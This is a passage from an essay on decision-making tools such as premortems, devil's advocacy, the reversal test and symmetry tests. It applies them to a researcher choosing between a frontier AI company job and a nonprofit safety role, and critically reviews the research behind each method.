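Mara therefore needn't worry about writing a third or a tenth objection. There isn't good evidence that a long list works better than a short one either, and a quota might lead her to add objections she doesn't take seriously. Struggling to reach ten would mainly show that ten objections are hard to think of. But if she spends an afternoon looking for one good objection, asks people who would know, and finds nothing, that is some evidence that her premise is sound.

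### Arguing against Mara's first premise

Suppose Mara gives her premise about the runner-up a 75 percent chance of being true and sits down to argue against it.

She first writes that the company might not find anyone else who wants the job. This objection to her premise is useless because plenty of people want a job that pays $600,000 a year, so she can dismiss it immediately. She may even feel more confident afterwards, having considered the other side and found it weak. People who want to keep a belief have an incentive to choose objections like this, and the procedure doesn't prevent them from doing so.

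Her next, more specific attempt questions her assumption that the company has one vacancy, which will go to the runner-up if she refuses. If the company is as short of talent as 80,000 Hours suspects, it might hire everyone who meets its standard. Whether the runner-up gets an offer would then depend only on meeting that standard, not on Mara's decision, so nobody would take her place if she refused.

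This objection could change her mind because it depends on a fact about the company that she doesn't yet know. Suppose she thinks her premise is 90 percent likely to be true if there is a single vacancy, but only 15 percent likely if the company hires everyone who is good enough. Her original figure of 75 percent then implies that she was 80 percent sure there is a single vacancy, since 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75. She had never asked whether she had grounds for that 80 percent. If she finds that she has none and lowers it to 50 percent, her confidence in the premise drops to about 53 percent, even though she has learned nothing new about the company.

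To find out, Mara could ask the recruiter whether anyone would replace her, but recruiters like to tell candidates they are irreplaceable, so the answer might be flattery. It would be better to ask the team what happened the last time somebody turned down an offer. If they hired the next person on the list within a month, the single vacancy looks likely, and she should become more confident in her premise. If they went on hiring at the same rate and never filled that place, she can't justify accepting by saying the runner-up would otherwise take the job.

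## Premortems and red teams: assuming the decision has failed

Asking how the company fills its vacancies would test only one of Mara's premises. In a premortem she would assume that the whole decision had failed. The psychologist Gary Klein devised the method for teams planning a project. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes five steps:

1. The team hears the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
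3. For a few minutes, everyone separately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
4. Each person reads out one reason in turn, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. The manager later goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was preparing new software for military planners. A man who had said nothing in a long earlier meeting pointed out that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on some laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version, which they had been reluctant to mention.

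In a premortem, people assume that the decision has failed, so they can't dismiss failure as unlikely, as they could if they were only considering the opposite of their view. An organisation can also use a red team, in which people from outside the decision attack it, whether or not they assume that it failed. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) recommend premortems for national security plans, and Miller had earlier led an outside red team that reviewed American military concepts. He says that in about two dozen reviews, the team always learned something new from a premortem. This is an enthusiast's recollection, and it doesn't show how much the new information mattered.

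### The 30 percent claim

Klein supports the method with 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which means imagining that a future event has already occurred. According to Klein, they found that it makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes.

Collins explains in *The premortem* that people in the 1989 study who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30 percent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The researchers didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. If Mara thought of thirteen ways the job could go wrong instead of ten, the extra three might all be trivial. A medical paper, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, exaggerates the result further. It credits the 1989 study with a 30 percent gain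 in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes, but the study didn't measure forecasting accuracy.

The comparison Collins describes suggests that treating the outcome as certain matters more than imagining oneself in the future. Mara should therefore write "I regret joining, because" rather than "I might regret joining if". She probably doesn't need to picture the day of her resignation in detail.

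### Whether premortems improve decisions

Collins calls the research on premortems thin, and much of it measures only confidence. He reports that Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) had 178 university students assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost about twice as much confidence in it as students who listed its pros and cons, or only its cons. They also regained the most confidence after thinking of solutions. They may have improved the plan, or thinking of solutions may just have reassured them. Mara could feel reassured without having solved anything if she imagined being trapped by her shares and then thought, "I'd just leave anyway".

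Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students assess a plan for getting people to change their passwords after a possible security breach. Those who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who worked alone lost about as much confidence as those who worked in groups. This is mildly encouraging for Mara, who has no team, but the sample was too small to show that groups add nothing. Groups may also help in a way that confidence ratings don't measure, since the man with the laptops in Klein's example knew something the others didn't.

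*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), the largest recent test, reports three preregistered studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in all. Participants predicted basketball or football results, set themselves health goals, or estimated how many anagrams they would solve. Some then imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons, while others imagined doing well. Those who imagined failure became less confident, but also more likely to blame things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck. They did no more than the others to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction.

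Blaming luck for a wrong basketball prediction is often reasonable. But luck also helps people make correct predictions, and people who imagined success gave it less credit. The same habit would be more harmful in Mara's case, because she could blame her imagined regret on a reckless competitor or a weak government and never consider what she had done herself.

The best evidence that premortems improve plans comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which Collins also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to small teams, which had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project, so the researchers knew what had gone wrong. Experts scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that used a premortem found more risks that were both original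 and plausible than teams that brainstormed, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the rare, serious problems that people on the real project had missed.

There is also a little evidence about performance. Army cadets working in teams on timed field exercises committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used standard military planning. But the engineers and cadets were improving plans they had to carry out or assess anyway. None of these studies tested whether people became better at deciding whether to go ahead, or whether they lost more confidence in bad plans than in good ones.

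Some advocates would say that Mara is using the premortem for the wrong purpose. Koller and Lovallo say that it belongs after the decision to proceed, to reduce risks rather than reopen that decision. Nobody then has to fear that a good objection will stop the project. *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* instead places the meeting just before the final commitment, which is when Mara needs it. But then she has the same incentive to imagine mild failures as she had to choose weak objections. Koller and Lovallo also advise against letting a project's champion run its premortem, and Mara is both the champion and the only member of the team. She could reduce the problem by asking someone else to read her stories and add one she has avoided.

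### Devil's advocates and people who disagree

Mara could go further and set up a small red team. Research on dissent suggests that talking to someone who really thinks she should refuse will help her more than asking a friend who agrees with her to play devil's advocate, though asking the friend would be easiest.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment that separated a dissenter's sincerity from the quality of the dissenter's arguments. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and learned that two other people shared their preference for a low sum. A third person either agreed or argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The researchers had written the dissenter's arguments in advance, so both groups heard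 the same ones. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) reports that in an earlier comparison of the two, the devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of support for their original view. The paper's own experiment measured the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced. Varol (2018) summarises the research as showing that sincere dissent improved both, while groups with an appointed devil's advocate did little better than groups with no dissenter. Charlan Nemeth explains in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

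Despite these results, a devil's advocate may still be useful to Mara. Nemeth thinks dissent helps partly by breaking a group's unanimity, and Mara may not be facing a unanimous group. A friend playing the role might also know that the company has a long shortlist, which would be worth hearing whether or not the friend was sincere. On the other hand, identical scripts may understate the advantage of real opponents, who have usually thought about their position longer and know better arguments for it.

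A premortem also involves pretending, since nobody in the room believes the project has already failed. It may avoid the devil's advocate's problem because people use the pretence to voice doubts they really have, as the man with the laptops did, rather than invent objections to fill a role. If so, Mara's most useful stories will probably draw on a worry she had been putting aside.

### Mara regrets joining

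Mara imagines that it is three years later and she wishes she had refused the offer. She writes four explanations for her regret, making sure that some involve her own choices.

One is that she made the models better without making them safer. She found a cheaper way to train them, the company released its next system four months early, and its rivals copied the method. Nobody asked her about releases, so her caution made no difference. Before signing, she could ask what the last two people to join the team worked on in their first year, and whether anyone at her level has ever delayed a release. If nobody has, she may well be more careful than the runner-up, but her caution would hardly matter.

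Another explanation is that the company changed. A competitor released a stronger model, and within months the company had weakened its safety rules and moved Mara to a product team. She can compare the company's current safety policy with earlier versions to see what was removed, and look up what its rivals were doing at the time. She can also check whether her contract lets the company reassign her without her agreement.

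Or perhaps she wanted to leave after two years and didn't. If her shares vest in equal yearly amounts and keep their value, she would still have had $600,000 left to vest. She waited for the next instalment, and then for the one after that. Meanwhile she had bought a house that she couldn't afford on a nonprofit salary. To guard against this, she could read the equity agreement to see what she would forfeit, when she could sell, and whether former employees may criticise the company. She could also work out a household budget based on $200,000 a year and write down a rule for when to quit.

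In the last story, the failure was gradual. The safety tests were running late before one release, and the team agreed to finish them afterwards. It did the same for the next release, with less discussion. Mara liked her colleagues, and they saw no problem. In her third year, she approved a model despite a test result she would once have considered a reason to stop. She noticed the change in her judgment only when she came across an old email in which she had said that such a result would be a reason to stop.

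A premortem can easily miss this kind of failure, because Mara wouldn't regret anything if her standards had moved far enough. She has to judge the imagined outcome by the standards she holds now. She could write down today how she would decide a few specific cases, such as whether to release a model before the tests are complete. Then she could ask people who have worked at the company for three years how they would have answered when they arrived and how they would answer now. If they have all become more lenient, she should ask what changed their minds. New evidence that the tests were unnecessary would be a good reason, but having got used to skipping them would not.

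None of these stories is evidence that Mara should refuse, because anyone told to explain a failure will find an explanation, even for an excellent decision. Explaining an outcome can also make it seem more likely. Only what she learns from the company, its employees and the contract should change her mind.

### Mara regrets declining

If Mara imagined only a disastrous career at the company, she would bias herself towards refusing. Miller and Rosenblum warn that people can use a premortem in a futile effort to remove all risk, and that a plan with very little risk may also have little benefit. Klein now teaches a variation for weighing risk against inaction, which ShadowBox Training's *The Power of Pre-mortems* calls the "Double-Barreled approach". *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a two-sided premortem for forecasts made by language models. The model is told that the consensus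 forecast was badly wrong and has to explain why, assuming first that it was too high and then that it was too low.

Mara can do the same by supposing that she took the nonprofit job and regrets it three years later. Perhaps the nonprofit never got access to the strongest models, so she spent her time studying systems the companies had already replaced. She can ask what access the nonprofit has now and whether a company could withdraw it. Perhaps the nonprofit's main donor lost interest. She can ask how many months of funding the nonprofit has. Or perhaps her replacement at the company dropped a safeguard she would have fought for.

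In a quieter version of this failure, Mara wrote careful reports, her friends admired them, and she gradually stopped asking whether anyone at the companies had acted on them. Before choosing the nonprofit, she could ask it for an example of a company decision that its work changed, and check the example with someone at that company.

She should spend as long on these stories as on the others, because the harm from declining is harder to imagine. An employee may see what her work led to, but nobody will tell Mara about the safeguard she would have saved. The number of stories on each side means little, since she could always invent another. But the same answer can bear on both decisions. If nobody at her level has ever influenced a release, she has less reason to expect to do any good by joining, and less reason to fear that the company would lose a safeguard without her.

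## The reversal test: would one choose this job again from outside?

In one of her premortem stories, Mara wanted to leave the company after two years and kept putting it off. Suppose she took the job and, two years later, thinks she ought to stay. She may have good reasons, or she may be staying because she is already there and finding the reasons afterwards. The second would be status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. The reversal test is a way to look for this bias, though its inventors designed it for a very different question.

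### Raising and lowering intelligence

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) discusses whether to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering. Many people think this would turn out badly even if the method were safe and cheap. They fear, for example, that people would invent worse weapons or become bored more easily. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would presumably say no. They must then believe that a small change in either direction would make things worse, a surprising belief about a level nobody chose.

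The general test has four steps:

1. Someone thinks that changing a parameter, meaning a quantity such as average intelligence, would have bad consequences overall.
2. They consider changing the same parameter in the opposite direction.
3. If they think this would also have bad consequences overall, they have to explain why no change to the parameter could improve matters.
4. If they can't, there is reason to suspect them of status quo bias.

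The third step shifts the burden of proof, for a mathematical reason. A value is a local optimum if it is better than the values just above and just below it. A quantity that can vary over a wide range usually has only a few such points, so it would be a coincidence if its present value were one of them. Someone who wants more or less of the quantity doesn't have to assume this coincidence. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement partly because it would give parents too much influence over their children. He seems to think they already have too much, so Bostrom and Ord accept that his view may pass the reversal test.

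People can also pass the test by explaining why the current state happens to be the best one. Evolution, for example, has probably made the human heart close to the best size for the body. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this defence works for intelligence, partly because modern life makes different demands from life on the savanna, and partly because evolution favours having descendants rather than living well. Another defence is that any change would cause more trouble than it is worth. If everyone became four inches taller, nobody would gain much, and clothes and buildings would no longer fit.

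Bostrom and Ord designed the double reversal test mainly to deal with worries about the burdens of change. They imagine that a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to compensate, and it seems obvious that people should take it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than at the start. It would be absurd to add more poison to prevent this, so people would end up accepting the same increase they had called harmful.

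In general terms, someone who rejects both an increase and a decrease in a parameter imagines that a natural event is about to move it, and asks whether counteracting the event would be good. If so, they imagine that the event's effect is about to wear off, and ask whether undoing the countermeasure would be good. If undoing it would not be good, there is a strong initial case for taking the measure now, even without such an event. The poison story works because "the status quo" can mean either the present level or whatever happens if nobody acts. These are usually the same, but they differ when the poison disappears.

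Bostrom and Ord support their tests with arguments, not an experiment. They infer that status quo bias affected a judgment if the judgment changes after someone applies the test. This inference is hasty because a leading question can also change a judgment. There is better evidence that the bias exists, including when people choose jobs.

### People who already have the job

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students a questionnaire about imaginary decisions, including a choice between jobs at different colleges. Some students compared new offers, while others were told they already worked at one of the colleges. When an East Coast college and a West Coast college both made new offers, 74 percent of the students chose the East Coast. Among students told they already worked at the West Coast college, only 21 percent chose the East Coast.

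Few of the other comparisons showed such a large difference. In a choice between a different West Coast college and one in the Midwest, 80 percent chose the West Coast college if they already worked there and 68 percent chose it if they worked in the Midwest, a difference that could easily be chance. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if half the students would choose an option from a neutral list, about 59 percent would choose it when it was the status quo. The effect was smaller when people had a strong preference.

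After the experiment, most students accepted that people in general favour the status quo but were slightly sceptical that they did so themselves, which is the bias blind spot again. Samuelson and Zeckhauser saw no obvious remedy beyond urging people to weigh the options evenly. In the experiments by Lord and colleagues, a similar instruction worked less well than telling people to consider the opposite.

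*Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the questions in two preregistered experiments with a little over 300 Americans each. The bias appeared again in the questions about jobs, investments and a safety budget, and the effect for jobs was generally larger than in the original. But there was little sign of the bias when people chose the colour of a car they had ordered.

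The failure with the car suggests that some of the preference for the present job may have been sensible caution. Changing the car's colour would take one call to the dealer, and the buyer would know exactly what to expect. Changing jobs is expensive and uncertain, and participants who imagined working at a college may have assumed they knew things about it that the question didn't mention, such as what their colleagues were like. Xiao and colleagues doubt that participants thought about an imaginary job in such detail, but Mara knows such things about her real one.

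### Levitt's coin tosses

These questionnaires can't show whether people who stay in their jobs would be better off leaving. Comparing them with people who quit wouldn't show it either, because the two groups probably differed to begin with. The economist Steven Levitt got around this problem in *Heads or Tails* (2020) by inviting people who were struggling with a decision to toss a virtual coin on a website. Heads usually meant making the change and tails meant leaving things alone. He analysed 22,511 tosses, of which 2,186 were about quitting a job, and surveyed people again after two and six months.

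For important decisions as a group, which included ending relationships and going back to school, people whose coin landed heads were about 11 percentage points more likely to make the change. Levitt estimated that making the change raised happiness by about two points on a ten-point scale after six months, though he found no clear effect at two months. People also tended to delay, making fewer changes than they had predicted in the first two months but catching up by six.

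Levitt estimates that quitting a job raised happiness by 5.2 points after six months, but this large estimate depends on very few people. Those who got heads were only 7 percentage points more likely to have quit than those who got tails, and the published figures imply that the heads group was about 0.36 points happier on average. If the coin affected happiness only by making people quit, that whole difference must come from the extra 7 in every 100 who quit, and dividing 0.36 by 0.07 gives roughly 5.2.

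This calculation multiplies small errors by about fourteen. If people who got tails were a tenth of a point less happy because they resented being advised to stay, that alone would add 1.4 points to the estimated benefit of quitting. Even without such errors, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from less than one point to more than nine. An increase of five points is also hard to believe when the average participant already scored about seven out of ten. Levitt acknowledges that his estimates for individual decisions are imprecise. The result suggests that some people stay in jobs too long, but it is very weak evidence of how much they lose by staying.

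The participants had also selected themselves. Most came through the blog, podcast and social media of *Freakonomics*, the popular economics series that Levitt co-writes. They tended to be young, male and highly educated, and they were undecided and liked the idea of letting a coin help. The comparison between heads and tails is still fair, but this self-selection limits who the result applies to. If Mara is confident that she should stay, she isn't much like these participants.

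Many participants also dropped out. Levitt received 13,935 completed surveys after two months and 8,159 after six, partly because the study ended before some people were due the six-month survey. Using reports from friends whom participants had named in advance, he found that people who followed the coin were more likely to reply. He estimates that this could account for 25 to 30 percent of the coin's apparent influence on important decisions at six months.

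The conclusion about happiness would be less reliable if happy people who got heads and unhappy people who got tails had been especially likely to reply. The friends' reports showed no sign of this for important decisions. But at six months this check covered fewer than 500 people, so it could have missed a modest distortion, and the estimate for jobs is sensitive to distortions of that size.

In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends choosing change whenever you can't decide. That is a strong recommendation to base on volunteers' reports of their own happiness. It suits Mara even less, because she might be happier at the nonprofit but do less good there.

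### Fitting the test to Mara's job

Bostrom and Ord's test applies directly to the parts of Mara's job that are quantities. Suppose she spends 80 percent of her time making models more capable and the rest making them safer. If she would object to both 70 and 90 percent, she should be able to explain why 80 is about right. Saying that her manager set the figure would not explain why it is best.

Leaving is different because it has no opposite, so Mara can't check whether she would dislike the opposite too. The argument about local optima is also weak here. When there are only two jobs to compare, one is usually better, and it is no great coincidence if that is the one she has, especially since she chose it. Bostrom and Ord say that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and leaving a job is a large change.

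They say in passing that the test can help with individual decisions, but their argument for it concerns quantities that vary continuously. In *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they recognise, and that they overlooked a way of meeting the burden of proof. Quitting a job is different from adjusting a quantity, so there is good reason to accept that limit here. Mara doesn't have to prove that her job is at some rare best point, but she can still ask whether her preference for it depends on already having it.

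*Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (Nebel, 2015) describes evidence of status quo bias that suits a yes-or-no choice better. If someone would stop preferring an outcome on learning that it wasn't the status quo, that is a good sign of the bias, while still preferring it is a good sign that they have other reasons. Mara can use this to ask two questions about her job.

**The reapplication question.** Mara imagines that she already works at the nonprofit, with the skills and knowledge she has now, and sees her current role at the company advertised. Would she apply for it on today's terms?

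The terms of Mara's job may have changed since she accepted it. Suppose the company gave her team a vote on releasing new models, then reduced this to a right to comment, and later stopped asking for comments. Each change seemed too small to resign over. An applicant today would see only that people in this role have no influence over releases, which might be enough to deter them. If Mara wouldn't apply for the job now, she needs a reason for staying that an equally skilled applicant wouldn't have.

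Mara imagines that the company closed her team and she moved to the nonprofit. A year later, she likes her colleagues and has a project under way. The company then reopens the team and offers her the old job back. She asks herself whether she would return.

In this story, status quo bias would favour the nonprofit. If Mara would still go back to the company, her preference for it probably doesn't depend on already working there. But if she would stay at the nonprofit, even though she wouldn't leave the company for it now, she would keep whichever job she had. She might be biased, or she might reasonably think that the difference between the jobs isn't worth the trouble of moving.

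The return question resembles the double reversal test but is weaker. In that test, society still has to adjust to being more intelligent after the poison disappears, so anyone who welcomes the increase has accepted the difficulty of adjusting. In Mara's story, the closure has already forced her through the difficulty of leaving, so her refusal to go back doesn't show that she should take on that difficulty now.

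A version of the reapplication question avoids this problem. Mara imagines that her contract expires on Friday and that she can renew it by sending one email. If she doesn't send it, she will start at the nonprofit, with all the inconvenience of a real move. If she wouldn't send the email, she thinks leaving is worth the inconvenience, so she can't give the inconvenience as her reason for staying.

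### Good and bad reasons to stay

Mara should estimate how much she would lose by moving, because even a careful thought experiment can't show her that. Suppose she would lose six months of useful work while settling in at the nonprofit, and would then do 20 percent more good per year than at the company. Over five years, she would do the equivalent of 4.5 × 1.2 = 5.4 years of her present work if she moved, compared with 5 if she stayed. Over two years, she would do only 1.8 if she moved, compared with 2. She would break even after three years.

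The numbers are invented, but they illustrate Bostrom and Ord's point that a change is disruptive once and may bring benefits for much longer. The same reasoning can favor staying. If Mara believes that the next two years will decide how AI turns out, she has a respectable reason not to spend six months of them settling in, though she should check that she believed this before she needed a reason to stay.

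Some of what she knows about the company's systems would be useless elsewhere, and she wouldn't get that value back after six months. Her estimate of how much good she would do each year at the nonprofit should include this loss. It is a reason to stay as long as the skills do some good in her current job. Being unusually efficient at work that speeds up a dangerous race would be a reason to leave.

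Risk is a weaker defence. Nebel accepts that people can reasonably prefer a satisfactory option they know to one they don't. But Bostrom and Ord point out that an uncertain change may also turn out better than expected. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from changing outweigh the expected gains. Staying isn't obviously the safe choice for Mara either, since she fears what her employer might build. She may still have good reasons, for her household's sake, not to risk her income, but they don't help her judge which job is better for the world.

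Nebel objects more fundamentally to the idea that favouring the status quo is always a mistake. One view he defends is that it can be rational to favour valuable things that already exist. If so, Mara doesn't have to treat her colleagues as interchangeable with equally pleasant people she hasn't met. She can reasonably want to keep this team together and finish this project, even if an outsider would see nothing special in either. She would overlook these reasons if she answered the reapplication question by imagining herself as a stranger to the team.

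This objection still holds for a job, but it justifies little. It gives Mara a reason not to exchange her team for one that is only as good or slightly better. It doesn't show that keeping the team together is worth a noticeable increase in the risk of catastrophe. It also applies only to things that are valuable, so she can't use it to defend the work itself without first showing that the work does good.

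Some reasons for staying fail the reversal test. The two years she has already put in are gone whether she stays or leaves, and treating them as a reason to continue can lead to escalating commitment, in which people put more into a failing plan because of what they have already put in. She is also responsible for staying as well as for leaving, even though only leaving may feel like a decision. Losing unvested shares would be a real cost to her, but it isn't evidence that her work is good for anyone else.

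Suppose Mara wouldn't apply for her job today, but says she stays because only she understands a tool that detects dangerous behaviour in the models. That would be a good reason, and she can check it by asking who could take over the tool. If a colleague could learn it in three months, her reason justifies staying for three months. If she finds after those three months that there is another tool only she understands, she should become suspicious of her reasoning.

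### Why the test can't detect eagerness to join

All these questions are meant to detect reluctance to leave a job. They wouldn't have helped Mara choose between her offers from the company and the nonprofit, because she didn't have either job yet and her problem was the $400,000 difference in annual pay.

When she imagines applying again from outside, the salary, the prestige and the interesting machines would still attract her as they did two years ago, and she could justify applying with the same four premises. If she would apply, she may only be repeating her original rationalization. Deciding not to apply would be more informative, because she would be turning the job down despite the pay.

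Status quo bias discourages someone with a comfortable job elsewhere from joining a frontier AI company. The reapplication question could correct that bias, but it would make an eager applicant more eager. Levitt's rule of thumb would also make that applicant more eager, since under it a person who couldn't decide whether to leave a university for such a company would have to leave.

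## Symmetry tests: hearing one's argument from someone else

In a symmetry test, unlike the reversal test, Mara imagines someone else earning the salary. She keeps the form of her argument, changes who makes it, and checks whether her verdict changes. For example, "Someone else would do it, and I would be more careful" may sound worse to her when a tobacco chemist says it about his own job.

Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, describes a check she calls the double standard test in her book *The Scout Mindset* (2021). People using it ask whether they are judging others by a standard they wouldn't apply to themselves. Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef's 'The Scout Mindset'* (2022) repeats her example of a Democrat who in 2009 was considering his party's plan to abolish the filibuster, which lets a minority in the US Senate block a vote. He imagined George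 W. Bush using a similar tactic to pass a war budget, and admitted, "I wouldn't like it one bit."

Galef's selective skeptic test applies the same idea to evidence. She had found plenty of flaws in a study that seemed to show that people succeed by defending their beliefs at all costs. Then she imagined the study had found the opposite, and realised she would have happily put it in her book. She went back over the studies she had planned to cite and dropped most of them.

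These examples are persuasive, but the research on double standards is less clear. *Preregistered Replication and Extension of "Moral Hypocrisy"* (Robertson, Akles and Van Bavel, 2024) failed to reproduce a 2007 study of whether people judge their own unfair acts more leniently than other people's.

### Choosing who makes the argument

Mara could imagine hearing her argument from an employee of a rival AI company. The technology and the pay stay the same, so if she rejects his argument but accepts her own, the reason must be a difference between the companies or the two people. She would notice a weak argument more easily if it came from a worker in an industry she dislikes. But that case differs from hers in many more ways, and her dislike may make her unfair to the worker.

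She could also imagine the argument coming from a stranger whose interests she doesn't know. She could replace the names in her written argument with "a researcher" and "an employer", then read it as if she didn't know whether the writer had an offer. She would then have less reason to favour or distrust the writer, though she would struggle to forget that she wrote it herself.

### The chemist, the engineer and the rival

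Suppose a cigarette company offers a chemist a large salary to make its cigarettes taste smoother. He says that if he refused, another chemist would take the job and be less careful about the additives. Mara isn't persuaded, because additives are a small part of what makes cigarettes deadly, and if he does his job well, more people will smoke.

When she looks for a difference between his case and hers, she thinks of the benefits, since AI might cure diseases and cigarettes won't. That difference is relevant, but it isn't in any of her four premises. If she needs the benefits to justify building AI, her argument about the runner-up doesn't justify it on its own, as she thought it did. She should also ask whether she would have accepted this difference before the offer. If a friend told her last year that AI would cure cancer, and she replied that the cures could wait until somebody knew how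 to make AI safe, she can't appeal to the cures now unless she has since learned something that changes her answer.

Mara finds it harder to dismiss an engineer who designs missile guidance systems. He says he would take more care than his replacement to spare civilians, and better guidance might spare some. Mara also thinks some countries need weapons to defend themselves. But she would want to know whether he could stop a sale to a government that bombs cities. If he couldn't, she would think his care achieved little, and she may have no more say over who uses her company's models. She is tempted to answer that her company has to stay ahead of less responsible rivals, but the engineer can say the same of his country. If Mara used to think this reasoning keeps arms races going, she didn't accept it before she got the offer.

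The researcher at the AI company she trusts least is the hardest to distinguish from her. He would build the same kind of system for similar pay, so she has to rely on her third premise, that her company is safer. She can reread old messages to see what she thought of her company before it wanted to hire her. If she used to rank the two companies about equally and can't name anything that has changed, the job offer may have improved her opinion.

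This comparison also raises a problem for her second premise. If careful people do good by taking the places of careless ones, they might do the most good at the company with the fewest careful people. Mara should then prefer that a careful researcher join the company she distrusts rather than her own. She may reasonably reply that a reckless company would ignore him, but then she has to show that her own company would listen to her.

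Jay Bailey, who was applying for a job at a frontier company and pledged to give away any extra pay, suggests a comparison with someone whose aims are closer to Mara's. An animal advocate leaves a campaigning group for a meat producer, where she earns three times as much and lobbies from the inside for better practices. Bailey accepts that this may be the best thing for the animals, but he thinks she should be very suspicious of her reasoning because she profits from its conclusion.

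Mara's pay would also triple. But the advocate plans to spend her time lobbying for better practices, while the company wants Mara to build its models. A closer comparison would be an advocate who took a job breeding faster-growing chickens and hoped to speak up for their welfare in meetings.

### Which verdict to revise

Suppose Mara still thinks that the chemist should refuse and that she should accept. Unless the cases differ in a relevant way, at least one of these verdicts is wrong, but the test can't show which. She could become consistent by deciding either that she should refuse too or that she judged the chemist too harshly. Someone determined to accept can therefore pass the test by judging the chemist more leniently.

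Galef had found specific flaws in the unwelcome study's method, and they would have been flaws whatever the study concluded. That gave her a reason not to become more lenient and accept it along with the welcome ones. Mara can do a similar check by writing down why she rejected the chemist's argument. If she thought his care would hardly reduce the harm, she can ask whether the same is true of hers. If she rejected his argument only because tobacco companies disgust her, her verdict on him deserves less weight.

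She has no financial stake in her verdict on the chemist, which is an advantage. But agreement between the two verdicts proves little, since a person who approves of every well-paid job would always pass the test.

The fact that Mara first thought of a difference after the offer arrived also proves little. She may have had no reason to consider it earlier, and it may be real, but the timing is a reason to examine it more closely.

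### When the difference is real

Suppose the company had instead offered Mara a job testing whether its models deceive their users, so that the deception could be prevented. No job at the cigarette company quite matches this one, because cigarettes kill people who use them as intended and testing won't make them safe, whereas research might make AI safe. Mara's rejection of the chemist's argument therefore gives her little reason to reject the testing job.

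But a poor comparison doesn't count in favour of the job either, and Mara should look for a better one. A safety engineer at a nuclear power station is a closer match. Mara approves of such engineers partly because she assumes somebody will shut the reactor down if an engineer finds a serious fault. She should ask whether the company would hold back a model because of her tests. If it wouldn't, part of her reason for approving of the engineer doesn't apply to her.

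She has to decide whether to take a job building the models. The tester's defence doesn't apply to that job, though she might be tempted to use it because she would work in the same building and worry about the same risks.

### People who rejected their own arguments

No experiment seems to have tested the double standard test itself. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, came close by getting people to judge their own arguments without realising it. They gave 237 Americans five logic puzzles online. Participants chose an answer to each puzzle and explained it. They then saw the puzzles again with answers and explanations supposedly from other people, and could change their minds.

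On one puzzle, the researchers presented participants' own answers and explanations as somebody else's, and told participants they had given a different answer. About half said afterwards that they had noticed the switch. Of the rest, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They did so more often when their original answer had been wrong (66 percent) than when it had been right (41 percent).

In a second experiment, 174 people first gave quick answers and then wrote arguments for them. Most kept their answers, and they were no more likely to abandon a wrong one than a right one. But when they saw one of their own arguments presented as another person's, those who didn't notice rejected 69 percent of the arguments for wrong answers and 43 percent of those for right ones.

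The participants were therefore better at judging their own arguments when they thought someone else had written them, but they still made many mistakes. Across the two experiments, 58 percent of the arguments they judged without recognizing them as their own supported wrong answers, including 69 percent of those they rejected and 44 percent of those they accepted. If Mara's test worked equally well and she began 58 percent sure that her argument was unsound, rejecting it when the chemist made it should make her only 69 percent sure.

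Mara's test may well be less accurate, because she knows the argument is hers. The participants also believed they had originally given a different answer, so they disagreed with the argument's conclusion as well as attributing the argument to someone else. Trouche and colleagues say that people examine arguments more thoroughly when they disagree with the conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe another experiment in which participants evaluated equally strong arguments in much the same way whether the source was highly trusted or highly distrusted. So who makes the argument may matter less than whether Mara disagrees with its conclusion. If so, the chemist is useful because Mara already thinks he should refuse, and an anonymous stranger might help her less.

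Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raises another doubt, that the people in the main analysis may not have been paying much attention. The analysis left out those who noticed the swap, who tended to be better at the puzzles. Inattention could explain why the others didn't recognise their own arguments, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected the bad ones more often than the good ones. There doesn't appear to be a direct replication. The puzzles also had correct answers, and nobody had a personal reason to prefer one answer.

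### Deciding behind a veil of ignorance

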